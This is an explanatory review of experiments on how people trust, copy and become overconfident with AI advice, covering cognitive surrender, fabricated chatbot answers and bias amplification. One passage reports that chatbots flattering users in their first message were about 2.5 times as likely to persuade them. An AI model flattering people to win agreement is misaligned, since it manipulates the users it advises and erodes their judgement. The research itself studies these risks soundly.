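In Study 2, 485 people had access to the chatbot on all but one of the seven puzzles, and about half of them had a 30-second limit for each puzzle. The limit cut accuracy on the puzzle without AI from 46.9% to 32.6%. Among the 315 people who consulted the chatbot at least twice, it did less damage:

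| Frequent users of the chatbot | No limit | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot right | 80.0% | 71.3% |
| Chatbot wrong | 20.4% | 12.1% |

Shaw and Nave conclude that a correct chatbot partly protects people from time pressure, but their evidence comes from people who chose to use the chatbot often. The conclusion makes sense for them, because copying an answer takes less time than working one out. Across all participants in the pooled studies, however, the time limit lowered accuracy by 13.5 percentage points both without AI and with a correct chatbot available.

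The time limit did not clearly make people less critical. Those who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers 72.3% of the time with the limit and 74.6% without it, whereas the rate should have risen if hurry makes people surrender. The pooled analysis did find a shift towards surrender, but it mostly reflects people failing to correct the chatbot. The share who rejected a wrong answer and found the right one fell by about 12 points, to 6.2%, while the share who rejected it and still got the puzzle wrong rose by about 8 points, to 13.8%. The latter group had noticed a problem, or had at least preferred their own answer, but hadn't solved the puzzle in time.

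### Pay and feedback

In Study 3, 238 of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the group without pay or feedback. They also followed its right answers slightly more often (92.2% against 87.6%), so they had become more selective, not just more suspicious.

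This is the best result in the three experiments for anyone hoping to protect deliberation. Still, people who had money at stake and saw their errors marked went along with most of the wrong answers. The accuracy figures are less encouraging too:

| | Without AI | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pay or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Pay and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

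Pay and feedback raised accuracy in every column, including the one without AI. Compared with working alone, wrong answers from the chatbot lowered accuracy by about 12 points without pay and feedback and 19 points with them. In both cases, people lost a little under 30% of the right answers they would have given alone. The comparison is rough because each participant solved only one puzzle without AI.

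Shaw and Nave always gave pay and feedback together, so it is unclear which one worked. Pay might make people try harder on any puzzle. Feedback might teach them that this chatbot was often wrong, or that the first answer to this kind of puzzle is usually a trap.

### The disappearance of "I don't know"

A careful person faced with a hard question may decide not to answer it, which philosophers call suspension of judgement. This wasn't an outcome in Shaw and Nave's experiments, but Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, made it the main outcome of five experiments with 3,132 participants.

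The participants answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online, so that a language model would probably invent an answer. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, invented answers fluently. When asked what Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*, it once replied that Monica, "played by Monica Bellucci", drives an Alfa Romeo. In the film, Monica is played by Paola Cortellesi and drives a Toyota. Participants could always decline to answer, and the researchers counted blanks, random typing and "I don't know" as suspension.

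In Study 1a, people without AI suspended judgement on 36% of the questions, while people who could ask the model did so on 6%. The live model failed to reply to about a tenth of requests, so in Study 1b, when someone asked, the researchers showed them one of three answers recorded earlier. People in that study suspended judgement on 44% of the questions without AI and 3% with it.

Studies 2 to 4 added a financial incentive for half of the participants, who gained ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost by suspending judgement. In Study 3, they saw a reminder of this with every question. In Study 4, the AI's answer appeared automatically, as it now often does in search engines, so participants no longer chose whether to see it.

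| | "I don't know" without AI | "I don't know" with AI | Right without AI | Right with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, no pay | 17.3% | 1.4% | 27.6% | 10.0% |
| Study 2, pay | 21.1% | 1.8% | 33.4% | 17.3% |
| Study 3, no pay | 31.7% | 1.7% | 27.8% | 10.5% |
| Study 3, pay | 40.7% | 7.8% | 26.9% | 16.0% |
| Study 4, no pay | 34.5% | 1.2% | 27.1% | 7.2% |
| Study 4, pay | 39.3% | 7.1% | 27.1% | 14.3% |

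In the no-pay condition of Study 2, the AI raised wrong answers from about 55% to 89% of all responses. Just under half of the increase replaced "I don't know" responses, and the rest replaced right answers. So besides filling gaps in their memory, people sometimes gave up a right answer that they knew or would have guessed.

People without pay seem to have copied the AI nearly all the time. Almost all of its recorded answers were wrong, but the researchers accepted one, which described the turtle in the film *Momo* as green. Another gave the *Beckham* uniform as white with dark blue trim, when "white" alone would have passed. Someone who copied every answer would therefore score between about 6% and 11%, and people without pay scored between 7% and 10.5%.

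Without AI, people suspended judgement between 17% and 44% of the time, depending on the experiment. Marcoccia and colleagues suspect that the lowest figure, in Study 2, arose because that study also asked people how confident they were, which may have nudged them to guess. The size of the fall with AI therefore depends on how the experimenter asks, but in all five experiments the rate fell almost to zero when people used AI without pay.

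### What payment restored

In Studies 3 and 4, having money at stake closed about a third of the accuracy gap between people with and without AI. In Study 3, this was partly because people with money at stake consulted the AI less, on an average of 4.53 of the six questions compared with 5.27 for the others. In Study 4, people couldn't avoid seeing the AI's answers, so those with money at stake must have overridden more of them. Marcoccia and colleagues infer that AI had changed people's willingness to use their own judgement rather than their ability to do so.

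Payment barely narrowed the gap in how often people suspended judgement. Among people who could lose money, those with AI still said "I don't know" on only 2% to 8% of questions, compared with 21% to 41% for those without it. Under the payment rule, answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above one half. In Study 3, people with AI got 16% of questions right and 76% wrong, which works out to a loss of about 36 cents over the six questions, compared with about three cents for people without AI.

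Before collecting the data, Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that payment would make people suspend judgement more often and that AI would weaken this effect. This interaction did not appear in any of the three experiments (p = 0.312, 0.506 and 0.784). In Study 3, payment raised the rate of suspension by 9 percentage points without AI and 6 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The relative increase was far larger with AI, where suspension more than quadrupled from a very low level. People with AI still responded to payment, but they suspended judgement so rarely without it that, even when paid, they did so far less often than people without AI.

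Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer lowers the threshold at which people decide they know enough. The data also fit a simpler account, in which the threshold stays the same and the AI's answer makes people feel they have passed it. In Study 2, people with AI and money at stake rated their confidence at 73.5 out of 100 on average. Under that study's payment rule, anyone who believed an answer had a 73.5% chance of being right would do well to give it. On this account, people applied a sensible standard to a mistaken belief about the answer. Researchers could separate the two accounts by comparing people with equal confidence and checking whether those with AI are still less likely to say "I don't know".

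If the threshold has moved, people may need encouragement to admit ignorance, but if their confidence is wrong, they need better information about when the AI fails. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the AI's reliability can't explain the result, because its advice was usually wrong. But the participants had no feedback and did not know this, so relying on the AI may have seemed sensible to them.

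Newer models would have caused fewer errors here. Marcoccia and colleagues also tried GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which all failed on Monica's car but were often right about the other films. No one has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree when an AI is usually right. They probably would, because they would have more reason to trust it. Most of the answers they gave instead would then be right, and the harm would be limited to the few questions where it was still better to admit ignorance.

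### Feeling surer than one should

The largest effect of AI in the film experiments was on confidence. In Study 2, people without AI or pay rated their confidence at 29.6 out of 100, and people with AI rated theirs at 75.9 while getting about a third as many answers right. The averages include "I don't know" responses, which people presumably rated low, but these can't explain much of the rise. Even if all of them had been rated zero, the average for the remaining answers without AI would be only about 36.

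Payment raised people's confidence from 29.6 to 37.7 when they didn't have AI, but made no significant difference when they did. The prospect of losing money for a wrong answer apparently did not make people with AI doubt what they had read.

Confidence rose much less in Shaw and Nave's Study 1, by 11.7 points, perhaps because it started at 65.3. A bat-and-ball puzzle feels easy even to people who get it wrong, so an adviser can raise their confidence less than on an obscure film question, where most people are aware that they don't know the answer until they are given one.

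In Study 3, Shaw and Nave asked people to rate their confidence after each puzzle. The average was 82.2 with the chatbot available and 77.5 without it. Confidence was about the same whether the chatbot was right or wrong, so people didn't sense that something was amiss when it was wrong. Their ratings were still somewhat informative, since a rating ten points higher went with 22% better odds of being right.

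Marcoccia and colleagues connect such findings to older work on internet search. Fisher, Goddu and Keil reported in 2015 that people who had searched online overrated how well they could explain things themselves, as though they already knew what was on the internet. A chatbot may have a stronger effect because it gives one definite answer, while a page of search results might show that sources disagree.

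In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) studied whether people can estimate how well they did with AI. The 246 participants used AI to work on 20 logic problems from the entrance test for American law schools. According to *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), they got about three more problems right than a standard baseline for the test, but overestimated their own scores by about four points.

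People commonly overrate themselves on such tests even without AI, which explains part of this error. But AI may have changed who overrates themselves. Normally the weakest performers overestimate their scores the most, which is known as the Dunning-Kruger effect. With AI, this pattern became flatter or vanished. One explanation is that everyone in the study was judging similar, fluent solutions from the same source, so they could no longer infer much about their score from their own skill. Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* adds that users who stop after one prompt get less out of ChatGPT than they realise.

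People also misjudge how much they use AI. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), people predicted they would use it on 33% of a set of simple tasks, but people who were given the tasks used it on 47%. There was no evidence that using AI saved them time or effort. If people also underestimate their use outside the experiment, asking them how much they rely on AI will give answers that are too low.

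*A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) provides broader but less rigorous evidence. It reports small to moderate declines in people's awareness of their own thinking, and in the accuracy of their judgements, when they routinely hand work to AI without reviewing it. Because the review focuses on negative effects, it can't be used to estimate how often they are absent. The randomised comparisons by Shaw and Nave and by Marcoccia and colleagues are better evidence that having AI available makes people surer of their answers.

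### Does copying an answer mean not thinking?

Shaw and Nave define surrender as a mental process but measure it by the answer a person gives. They looked at cases where someone consulted the chatbot and its answer was wrong. Across the three studies, people gave the chatbot's answer in 73.2% of these cases, which the researchers counted as surrender. In 19.7%, people rejected it and gave the right answer, which counted as offloading. In the remaining 7.1%, people rejected the chatbot's answer but gave another wrong one.

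A person's answer alone is not enough to justify either label. One person might read the chatbot's explanation, test it against the puzzle, make the mistake the puzzle is designed to prompt, and agree with the chatbot's wrong answer. She has still thought about the problem, though badly. Another might glance at the chatbot's answer, ignore it and solve the puzzle alone, but Shaw and Nave's measure counts this as offloading.

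Response times give some indication of whether people deliberate after seeing advice. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), participants stated a belief by moving a slider, saw an AI's recommendation and could then move the slider again. Those who took longer after seeing the recommendation were more likely to change their belief, and changed it more. This is the opposite of what one would expect if following advice usually meant not thinking. But it is weak evidence of deliberation, because moving a slider takes time. The slow switches in the self-diagnosis experiment are weak evidence for the same reason.

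Surrender may also be easier to produce with these puzzles than elsewhere. The chatbot's wrong answer was always the one that most people think of first, so it confirmed their intuition when they most needed to doubt it. Under De Neys's model, an adviser should suppress deliberation most when its answer matches the user's intuition. Real chatbots make other kinds of mistakes, some of which clash with what the user expects. If the chatbot had claimed that the ball cost 70 cents, more people might have checked. The film questions, by contrast, required hardly any reasoning, because a viewer either remembers the colour of a uniform or doesn't. These experiments measure how people decide whether they know something, and provide little evidence about whether they would follow an argument step by step.

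Study 3 partly tested surrender against a rival explanation, that people defer by a rule of thumb because they think the chatbot is usually right. Shaw and Nave reasoned that, if the rival explanation were correct, feedback would weaken this deference by showing people how often the chatbot was wrong. Rejections of wrong answers more than doubled, as the rival explanation predicts, though Shaw and Nave stress that a large effect remained. That remaining effect doesn't rule out the rival explanation either, because people had only seven puzzles, with about three wrong answers from the chatbot, in which to learn how unreliable it was.

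Neither set of experiments compared AI with a human adviser, so they can't show that people surrender to AI more readily than to a friend who is good at puzzles, or to an answer key. When the interviewer in the conference call raised the comparison with human experts, Nave and Shaw answered that AI is available at all hours, on any subject and with almost no effort. That is a good reason to expect people to defer to AI more often, but a weaker reason to think the mind does something new when they do, as the idea of a third system implies.

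The theory has drawn little published criticism so far, and several writers have adopted it without testing it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating chatbots as people, adopts the distinction between offloading and surrender. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) uses it to interpret results on students' mathematics. Shimabukuro (2026), in an essay written with help from the chatbot Claude, calls an update of the two-system view long overdue. The film experiments come closest to independent support. Marcoccia and colleagues also found that people with access to an AI that gave wrong answers became less accurate and more confident, and that financial incentives reduced the damage but did not eliminate it. However, they used different questions and a different model, and they did not test whether a third system exists.

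Shaw and Nave have responded to some of these objections in interviews. In the conference call, Nave agreed that surrendering to an AI makes sense when it is right, but said the important evidence is that people with access to a wrong AI do worse than they would without any AI, and feel surer of themselves. People would also do worse if they were deferring sensibly to an adviser they had reason to trust. Their greater confidence is harder to explain this way, although people who believe their adviser is good will also feel surer. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Is AI Changing How We Make Decisions?*, Shaw treats the question of when surrender is beneficial as still open.

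Shaw also described how surrender might reinforce itself. People begin by handing AI well-defined tasks such as writing code. They see it do these well, so their trust grows. They then ask it about matters where it is less reliable and they can't easily tell, and slip from offloading into surrender without noticing. This would be a closed loop, like the one in which the manager stopped asking the chatbot whether to dismiss people. Shaw and Nave's theory includes such changes among its hybrid routes, where repeated use of AI gradually reshapes a person's intuitions. Their experiments could not observe this, because each participant solved seven puzzles in a single session and the researchers chose every question.

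## How people learn, or fail to learn, when an AI is wrong

Pay and immediate feedback made Shaw and Nave's participants more likely to reject a chatbot's wrong answers. Outside an experiment, few people find out so quickly whether a chatbot was right. When they don't find out, they base their trust on what they take as signs that it was right, such as its agreement with them.

### Trust as a running count

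A simple model treats trust as an estimate of how often an adviser is right, which the user revises after every answer. The Beta distribution, a standard tool for estimating an unknown rate, does this with two numbers that work like counts of successes and failures:

expected accuracy = successes / (successes + failures)

Suppose the manager starts with 8 successes and 2 failures, so she expects a chatbot to be right 80% of the time. It then gives her five wrong answers. If she finds out each time, she adds five failures, and her estimate drops to 8/15, or 53%.

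Now suppose that nobody tells her the right answers, and she counts a conversation as a success whenever she ends up agreeing with the chatbot. It persuades her all five times, so she adds five successes and her estimate rises to 13/15, or 87%. If she had left these conversations out of the count because she couldn't tell who was right, her estimate would have stayed at 80%.

Her trust can survive even if she catches some of the errors. If she catches one of the five and counts the other four as successes, her estimate is 12/15, still 80%. She already expected a fifth of the answers to be wrong, so her trust falls only if she catches more than a fifth of the errors. Her trust also falls more slowly if she has a longer record to draw on. If she had started with 80 successes and 20 failures, catching all five errors would have lowered her estimate only to 76%.

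These numbers are invented, but there is some evidence that people fill in missing outcomes like this. *What is coded into memory in the absence of outcome feedback?* (Henriksson, Elwin and Juslin, 2010) reports three experiments that supported the idea that when people never see the outcome of a case, they remember the one they think most likely. If a chatbot has just persuaded someone that its answer is probably right, she may well remember it as right.

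### Five conversations with an adviser

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people learn how reliable a chatbot is. They ran four experiments and published their hypotheses before analysing the data. Participants answered 30 hard questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, each with two possible answers. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, in chats of about six messages, and answered those five again.

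In the first three experiments, the adviser was GPT-4.5, an older OpenAI model, instructed to argue for a particular answer. Over the first four questions, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. On the fifth, it always argued against the participant's answer, and the researchers recorded how often people switched answers.

In Experiment 1, 123 students were told the right answer after each conversation, while another 128 in Experiment 2 got no feedback. In both experiments, the fifth question was one the student felt unsure about. In Experiment 3, 420 students were randomly assigned to get feedback or not, and some got a one-line hint instead of a conversation. Their fifth question was one they had answered correctly and with great confidence (95% on average), so everyone who switched gave up a right answer. The table shows how often people switched after a conversation.

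| Adviser's record | Unsure, feedback | Unsure, no feedback | Sure and right, feedback | Sure and right, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% | 67% | 38% |
| Half right | 80% | 88% | not tested | not tested |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% | 21% | 48% |

When people got feedback, they followed an adviser with a good record far more often than one with a bad record, but without feedback the record made no detectable difference. In Experiment 3, people without feedback followed the always-wrong adviser slightly more often, at 48% against 38%, but that gap could easily be due to chance.

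Of the unsure students, 61% followed an adviser they had just seen fail four times in a row. They had little faith in their own answer, and if they began with the manager's 8 successes and 2 failures, four more errors would still leave them expecting 57% accuracy. But an adviser that is always wrong about two-option questions is as useful as one that is always right, because people can pick the opposite answer. Most of these students had not learned to do so after four examples.

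The 67% is also a mixed result for feedback. Two-thirds of these students gave up a right answer they were almost certain of because the adviser disagreed, compared with 38% of those who had the same adviser but no feedback. Feedback had shown them that the adviser was right on all four earlier questions, and that they had been wrong on two of those despite feeling very sure. Deferring to the adviser was sensible, and it failed because the researchers had rigged the last question. In ordinary use, too, learning that an adviser is reliable makes its next mistake harder to resist.

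Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in chatbots starts high and that people then lose it rather than gain it. On the first question in Experiment 4, before the chatbot had any record, it won over 83% of the people who disagreed with it. However, the first questions included more true advice than the last. When the researchers allowed for this, a good record raised the share of people the chatbot won over from 74% to 90%. That comparison was exploratory, but together with the 67% it suggests that people can also gain trust when someone confirms that the adviser was right.

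### Hints, human advisers and flattery

The hints in Experiment 3 stated which answer was correct, without giving a reason. On the last question, 17% of people followed a hint and 42% followed an adviser they had talked to. With feedback, a good record also raised the hints' success from 6% to 25%. Jones and colleagues found no clear sign that the record mattered more in conversation. So people may have been learning how reliable a signal is, as they would with a weather forecast, without forming any relationship with the adviser.

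Experiment 4 compared a newer model, GPT-5, with human advisers. Across all the questions, 83% of participants ended up with the answer GPT-5 argued for, compared with 65% for human advisers. A perfect record also made GPT-5 much more persuasive, but had less effect for human advisers. On the last question, GPT-5 persuaded 90% of participants if it had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time. Human advisers persuaded 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance.

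These human advisers were a weak comparison, though. They were other participants, whom the researchers told to argue for an answer they often didn't believe, and their messages were about a quarter as long as GPT-5's. When they had to defend a right answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for GPT-5. One said that Mount Everest was less than a mile tall. People who received arguments like that may not have given the adviser much credit when the answer turned out to be right. The experiment doesn't show how GPT-5 would compare with a physics teacher.

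Jones and colleagues also looked for tactics associated with persuasion. When a chatbot flattered someone in its first message, the odds that it would persuade them were about 2.5 times as high. This held after the researchers controlled for how the person had opened the conversation, but they didn't assign flattery at random, so it may not be why people were persuaded. Chatbots can persuade without much flattery. On the same questions, GPT-5 used flattery in 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5, and was still very persuasive.

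The evidence that people fail to learn without feedback comes from students at one American university, whose average age was about 21. Experiment 4 recruited a broader group of American adults, but all of them got feedback. Nobody earned money for right answers, and each person had only five short conversations in a single session. The adviser was also deliberately wrong every time, which makes it far worse than current chatbots on most questions. In one respect this makes the failure to learn more striking, because such a bad adviser should be the easiest kind to detect.

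### Results that come late or never come

The feedback in these experiments was immediate and always correct. Outside the laboratory, it often comes too late to help. If the manager uses an AI to hire two people a month, and judges each choice by whether the person stays for a year, she will have hired about 24 people before she learns how the first one turned out. By then, the company may have switched to another model, so she will be learning about a system she no longer uses. The result will also be hard to interpret, because people leave jobs for many reasons that no adviser could have foreseen. Jones and colleagues point out that for some questions, such as those about personal relationships or politics, people never get clear feedback on whether the advice was right.

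People also usually see only the result of the option they chose. *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021) gives the example of a college that rejects an applicant and so never finds out how they would have done. Missing results can also make the manager's AI look more accurate than it is. Suppose it assesses 100 applicants and recommends 50, of whom 40 would stay for a year. Of the 50 it advises against, 25 would also stay, so the AI is right about 65 of the 100. But if she follows all its advice, she sees 40 successes among 50 hires, and it seems to be right 80% of the time. If she also assumes that it was right about everyone she turned away, she will put its accuracy at 90%.

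Laboratory evidence on this kind of selective feedback is mixed. *Implicit Counterfactual Effect in Partial Feedback Reinforcement Learning* describes an experiment in which people chose repeatedly between options with different average rewards. Those who saw only the result of their own choice picked the better option 76% of the time, compared with 88% for those who also saw the result of the option they rejected. But Elwin, Juslin and colleagues (2007), in *Constructivist Coding*, found that people who learned from selective feedback performed no worse for it. Participants seemed to fill in the missing results from their general knowledge of the task.

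Filling in gaps like this should work when the knowledge used is sound and doesn't come from the adviser. But the manager's main evidence about the applicants she turned away is the AI's prediction that they would leave. If she fills the gap with that prediction, she can't use her count to find the AI's mistakes about them.

### Agreement as a sign of accuracy

When people can't see results, they can still see whether an adviser agrees with them. This is a better guide than it sounds. Pescetelli and Yeung (2020), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, give a formula for questions with two possible answers. If the user is right with probability a, the adviser is right with probability b, and their errors are independent, then

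agreement rate = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

A manager and an AI adviser agree when both are right or both are wrong. A manager who is right 70% of the time would agree with an 80% accurate adviser on 62% of questions and with a 60% accurate one on 54%. She would underrate both if she took these figures for their accuracy, but she would know which was better. Judging advisers by agreement fails if she is only guessing, because she is then right half the time and agrees with every adviser half the time, however accurate it is. The participants in Jones's first two experiments got 49% of the initial questions right, so they could have learned almost nothing from agreement.

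Pescetelli and Yeung suggest that people also weigh an adviser's agreement by their own confidence. Someone who is certain of an answer will blame the adviser for disagreeing, whereas someone who is unsure has less reason to. In their first experiment, 46 people judged which of two boxes contained more dots, with advice from four computer-generated advisers whose errors were independent of the participants' own. Accurate advisers influenced people's answers more than inaccurate ones did, even among people who got no feedback on individual answers.

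The second experiment separated accuracy from agreement. Without feedback, people rated an adviser as more competent when it agreed with them more often, whether or not it was accurate. In the third experiment, all the advisers were equally accurate and agreed with people equally often overall, but one agreed mainly when the person was already confident. Without feedback, people trusted this adviser most, but with feedback they trusted it least, apparently because it seldom told them anything useful.

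People's preference for advisers who agree with them can also affect whom they ask for advice. *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy* (Jaquiery and Yeung, 2024) reports nine experiments in which 360 people got to know two computer-generated advisers and then chose between them. Without feedback, people chose the more agreeable of two similarly accurate advisers a little over 60% of the time. When one adviser was accurate and the other agreeable, they had no consistent preference. Once they got feedback, they chose the agreeable adviser only 17% of the time.

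Without feedback, people found the more accurate adviser in the dots task, but not when they had to say whether historical events happened before or after a given date. They were right 71% of the time in the dots task and 59% of the time with the dates. The formula suggests that the difference between the advisers was easier to notice in the dots task, where the accurate one agreed with people on about five more questions out of 60 than the inaccurate one did. With the dates, it agreed on less than one more question out of 15, which hardly anyone could have noticed.

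Lu and Yin tested whether people rely more on an AI that has agreed with them. In their first experiment, 301 people predicted whether participants in speed dating would want to meet again. The first 20 cases were ones that people in a pilot study had felt confident about. Three versions of the AI were each right on 70% of these cases, but matched the usual human answer on 40%, 70% or 100% of them. On ten later cases, where all three versions gave identical advice, people relied more on the AI if it had agreed with them before, even when it was wrong. In a second experiment, the researchers told people the AI's overall accuracy on the first 20 cases, and past agreement no longer made a significant difference. Telling people an AI's overall accuracy may therefore be enough to stop them relying on agreement, even without feedback on each answer.

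*Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms* (Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues, 2022) found hardly any such effect. Its 493 participants predicted whether criminal defendants would be arrested again, with an algorithm that agreed with them on nine, five or one of ten hard cases. The amount of agreement barely changed how much they relied on the algorithm later. However, the researchers varied agreement on cases where people were unsure, so it gave them little evidence about the algorithm's quality, and they told everyone that its probability estimates were well calibrated. More agreement did make people more confident in their predictions, but only if they got no feedback. If that happens with chatbots, agreement could make users more confident in their own judgement even when it doesn't increase their trust in the chatbot.

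### Noticing a mistake without distrusting the adviser

People can sometimes recognise a bad adviser without being told, mostly when its advice is plainly worse than what they already know. Jones and colleagues describe an older experiment by Yaniv and Kleinberger, in which people estimated the dates of historical events and learned to discount poor advisers without feedback. An adviser that dates the American constitution to 1450, for example, is obviously unreliable. Errors are harder to notice when a question has only two options, because the wrong answer can't be so far off, and a chatbot can support it with a plausible argument.

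Knowledge also helps with two-option questions, if people have enough of it to feel sure. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an analysis of 27 people, who switched to an AI's differing answer 82% of the time when they were least confident and 36% when they were most confident. But confidence protects people only if it is justified. Jones and colleagues pooled their experiments and estimated that chatbots were 17 percentage points more persuasive when arguing for the truth among people who were 90% confident, but only about one point more persuasive among those who were 50% confident. People usually ask a chatbot about things they aren't sure of, and that is when they are worst at spotting its mistakes.

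Even the people who resisted false advice did not become warier of the adviser. In Experiment 3, when people received no feedback, 81% of those who disagreed with the chatbot on the first four questions switched to its answer when it was right, and 48% did when it was wrong. Whether it had been right or wrong on those four made no difference on the fifth. Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answer, but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

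The running count offers a simpler explanation. The always-wrong adviser disagreed with each student on only two of the four questions, and the student gave in on about one of those. Three apparent successes and one failure would lower the manager's starting estimate from 80% to 79%, while the estimate for the always-right adviser would rise to about 83%. With 97 people across the two groups, a difference that small would be hard to detect.

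The gap was small partly because the researchers had made every adviser agree with students on two of the first four questions, whatever its accuracy. Outside the experiment, a bad adviser would disagree with someone who knew the subject well more often than a good adviser would. She could learn from that without feedback, unless the adviser adjusted its answers to match hers.

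## How AI systems amplify small biases and pass them back

An AI that learns from people's judgements tends to make the same mistakes as they do, so they can't easily catch its errors by disagreeing with it. It may even show a larger systematic error than the one in the data it learned from, which is called bias amplification. In experiments with 1,401 people, Glickman and Sharot (2024, *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*) found that this larger error spread back to people, but that people's judgements also improved when the AI was accurate.

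### Judging sad and happy faces

In the main experiment, 50 people saw 100 arrays of 12 faces for half a second each and said whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the arrays were more sad. Participants said "more sad" 53.1% of the time, a bias of about three percentage points. The figure fell from 56.7% in the first of four blocks to 51.9% in the rest.

Glickman and Sharot then trained a neural network, of a type common in image recognition, on these 5,000 answers. When they tested it on 300 new arrays, half of which were more sad, it answered "more sad" 65.3% of the time. This was a 15-point bias, up from three points in the answers it was trained on.

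Next, 50 new people judged 150 arrays alone and said "more sad" 49.9% of the time, so they had no overall bias. They then judged 300 more, and for each one they gave an answer, saw the network's answer, and could change their own. When the network's answer differed from theirs, they switched 32.7% of the time.

The answers participants gave before seeing the network's are more revealing, because they couldn't have been copied. The share of these answers that were "more sad" rose from 50.7% in the first block with the network to 61.4% in the last. Either participants had begun to see the faces as sadder, or they had learned to say "sad" when in doubt. The percentages fit both explanations. Participants were never told the right answer, so the network's answers were their only guide.

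### Why the network enlarged the bias

The network's task in training was to predict people's answers, and a lopsided guess can be the best prediction when those answers are noisy. Suppose that people label 100 arrays at random, 53 as sad and 47 as happy, so that the pictures give no clue to the label. A network that also says "sad" 53% of the time at random will match the labels in

0.53² + 0.47² = 50.2%

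of cases. If it says "sad" every time, it will match 53%. The second policy is better, and it turns a three-point bias into the largest one possible, 50 points.

A network gains almost nothing by favouring one answer when the labels it learns from contain few errors. Suppose that people label 100 arrays, 50 happy and 50 sad, and their only mistakes are to call three happy arrays sad. A network that classifies the arrays by the pictures will match 97 of the labels. If it said "sad" more often, it would lose matches on the other 47 happy arrays.

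Glickman and Sharot checked this explanation by training the network on four sets of labels:

| Training labels | Labels that were correct | Bias in the labels | Network's accuracy | Network's bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answers | 100% | 0 points | 96% | 1 point |
| True answers, 3% switched to "sad" | 97% | 3 points | 94% | 3 points |
| People's answers | 63% | 3 points | 66% | 15 points |
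| Random answers with a slight lean | 50% | 3 points | 50% | 50 points |

People answered correctly only 63% of the time, so for many arrays the network could not reliably predict their answers from the picture, and it did best by favouring the more common answer.

The network trained on people's answers was also slightly more accurate than the people were (66% against 63%). It had averaged out some of their random errors but kept their shared bias. Someone who deferred to it might therefore judge a few more arrays correctly while becoming more biased. Glickman and Sharot accept that learning from an AI can be rational for someone who believes it is better at the task.

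The size of the effect also depends on the network having to choose one answer. If it had reported that 53% of people would call an array sad, it would have passed the bias on at its original size. So amplification is most likely where people's judgements vary a lot and a system turns them into a single verdict. For example, if managers disagree widely about who is underperforming but are slightly too harsh on average, a system that learns from their ratings to label each employee "adequate" or "inadequate" could label many more employees "inadequate" than the managers would.

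### Human advisers and swapped labels

To see whether people amplify each other's biases, Glickman and Sharot replaced the network with people. Fifty participants saw 100 arrays with answers from the original group, then judged ten new arrays alone. They said "more sad" 54.8% of the time, not significantly more than the original group's 53.1%. Another 50 people then worked with these human answers, and the share of their own first answers that were "more sad" barely changed, from 50.6% to 51.5%.

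This doesn't by itself show that people learn less from humans than from AI, because the network leaned towards "sad" by 15 points and the human advisers by only five, so there was much less bias to learn from the humans. Glickman and Sharot therefore ran two more groups of 50 in which they misled participants about where the answers came from.

| Source of the answers | What participants believed | Switched when the adviser disagreed | Rise in "more sad" first answers |
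|---|---|---|---|
| Network | AI | 32.7% | 6.4 points |
| Network | Person | 16.8% | 3.9 points |
| People | AI | 31.8% | 2.5 points |
| People | Person | 11.3% | 0.9 points |

The label had a large effect on whether people immediately switched to the adviser's answer. They switched about 32% of the time when they believed the adviser was an AI, whether or not it was. What people learned seems to have depended more on the adviser's answers than on the label. Averaged over both labels, the network raised "more sad" answers by about 3.5 points more than the human advisers did, while the "AI" label added about two points.

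People who thought the network was another person still learned its bias. They would probably also learn from a real person whose bias was as strong and consistent as the network's, but no human adviser in this experiment had such a bias.

### An accurate algorithm, a biased one and a noisy one

In another experiment, 120 people watched 100 moving dots for a second and estimated what percentage were moving from left to right. After 30 rounds alone, they did 30 rounds with each of three algorithms. The accurate one always gave the correct percentage. The biased one overestimated it by 25 points on average. The noisy one made errors of about the same size, but in both directions. Before seeing the algorithm's answer, participants gave their own estimate and decided how much weight to give the algorithm, so they had to judge it by its record.

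| | Participants' average bias | Participants' average error |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.6 points | 15.0 points |
| With the accurate algorithm | 1.3 points | 13.5 points |
| With the biased algorithm | 2.7 points | 14.7 points |
| With the noisy algorithm | 1.2 points | 14.4 points |

Only the biased algorithm made people significantly more biased than they had been alone, and only the accurate one significantly reduced their errors. The biased algorithm shifted people's estimates by about two points, a twelfth of its own bias, and their average error did not increase. A shift that small is hard to notice in one person's estimates, which were usually off by about 15 points. It matters more when someone combines many people's judgements, which tends to cancel out random errors but not a shared bias.

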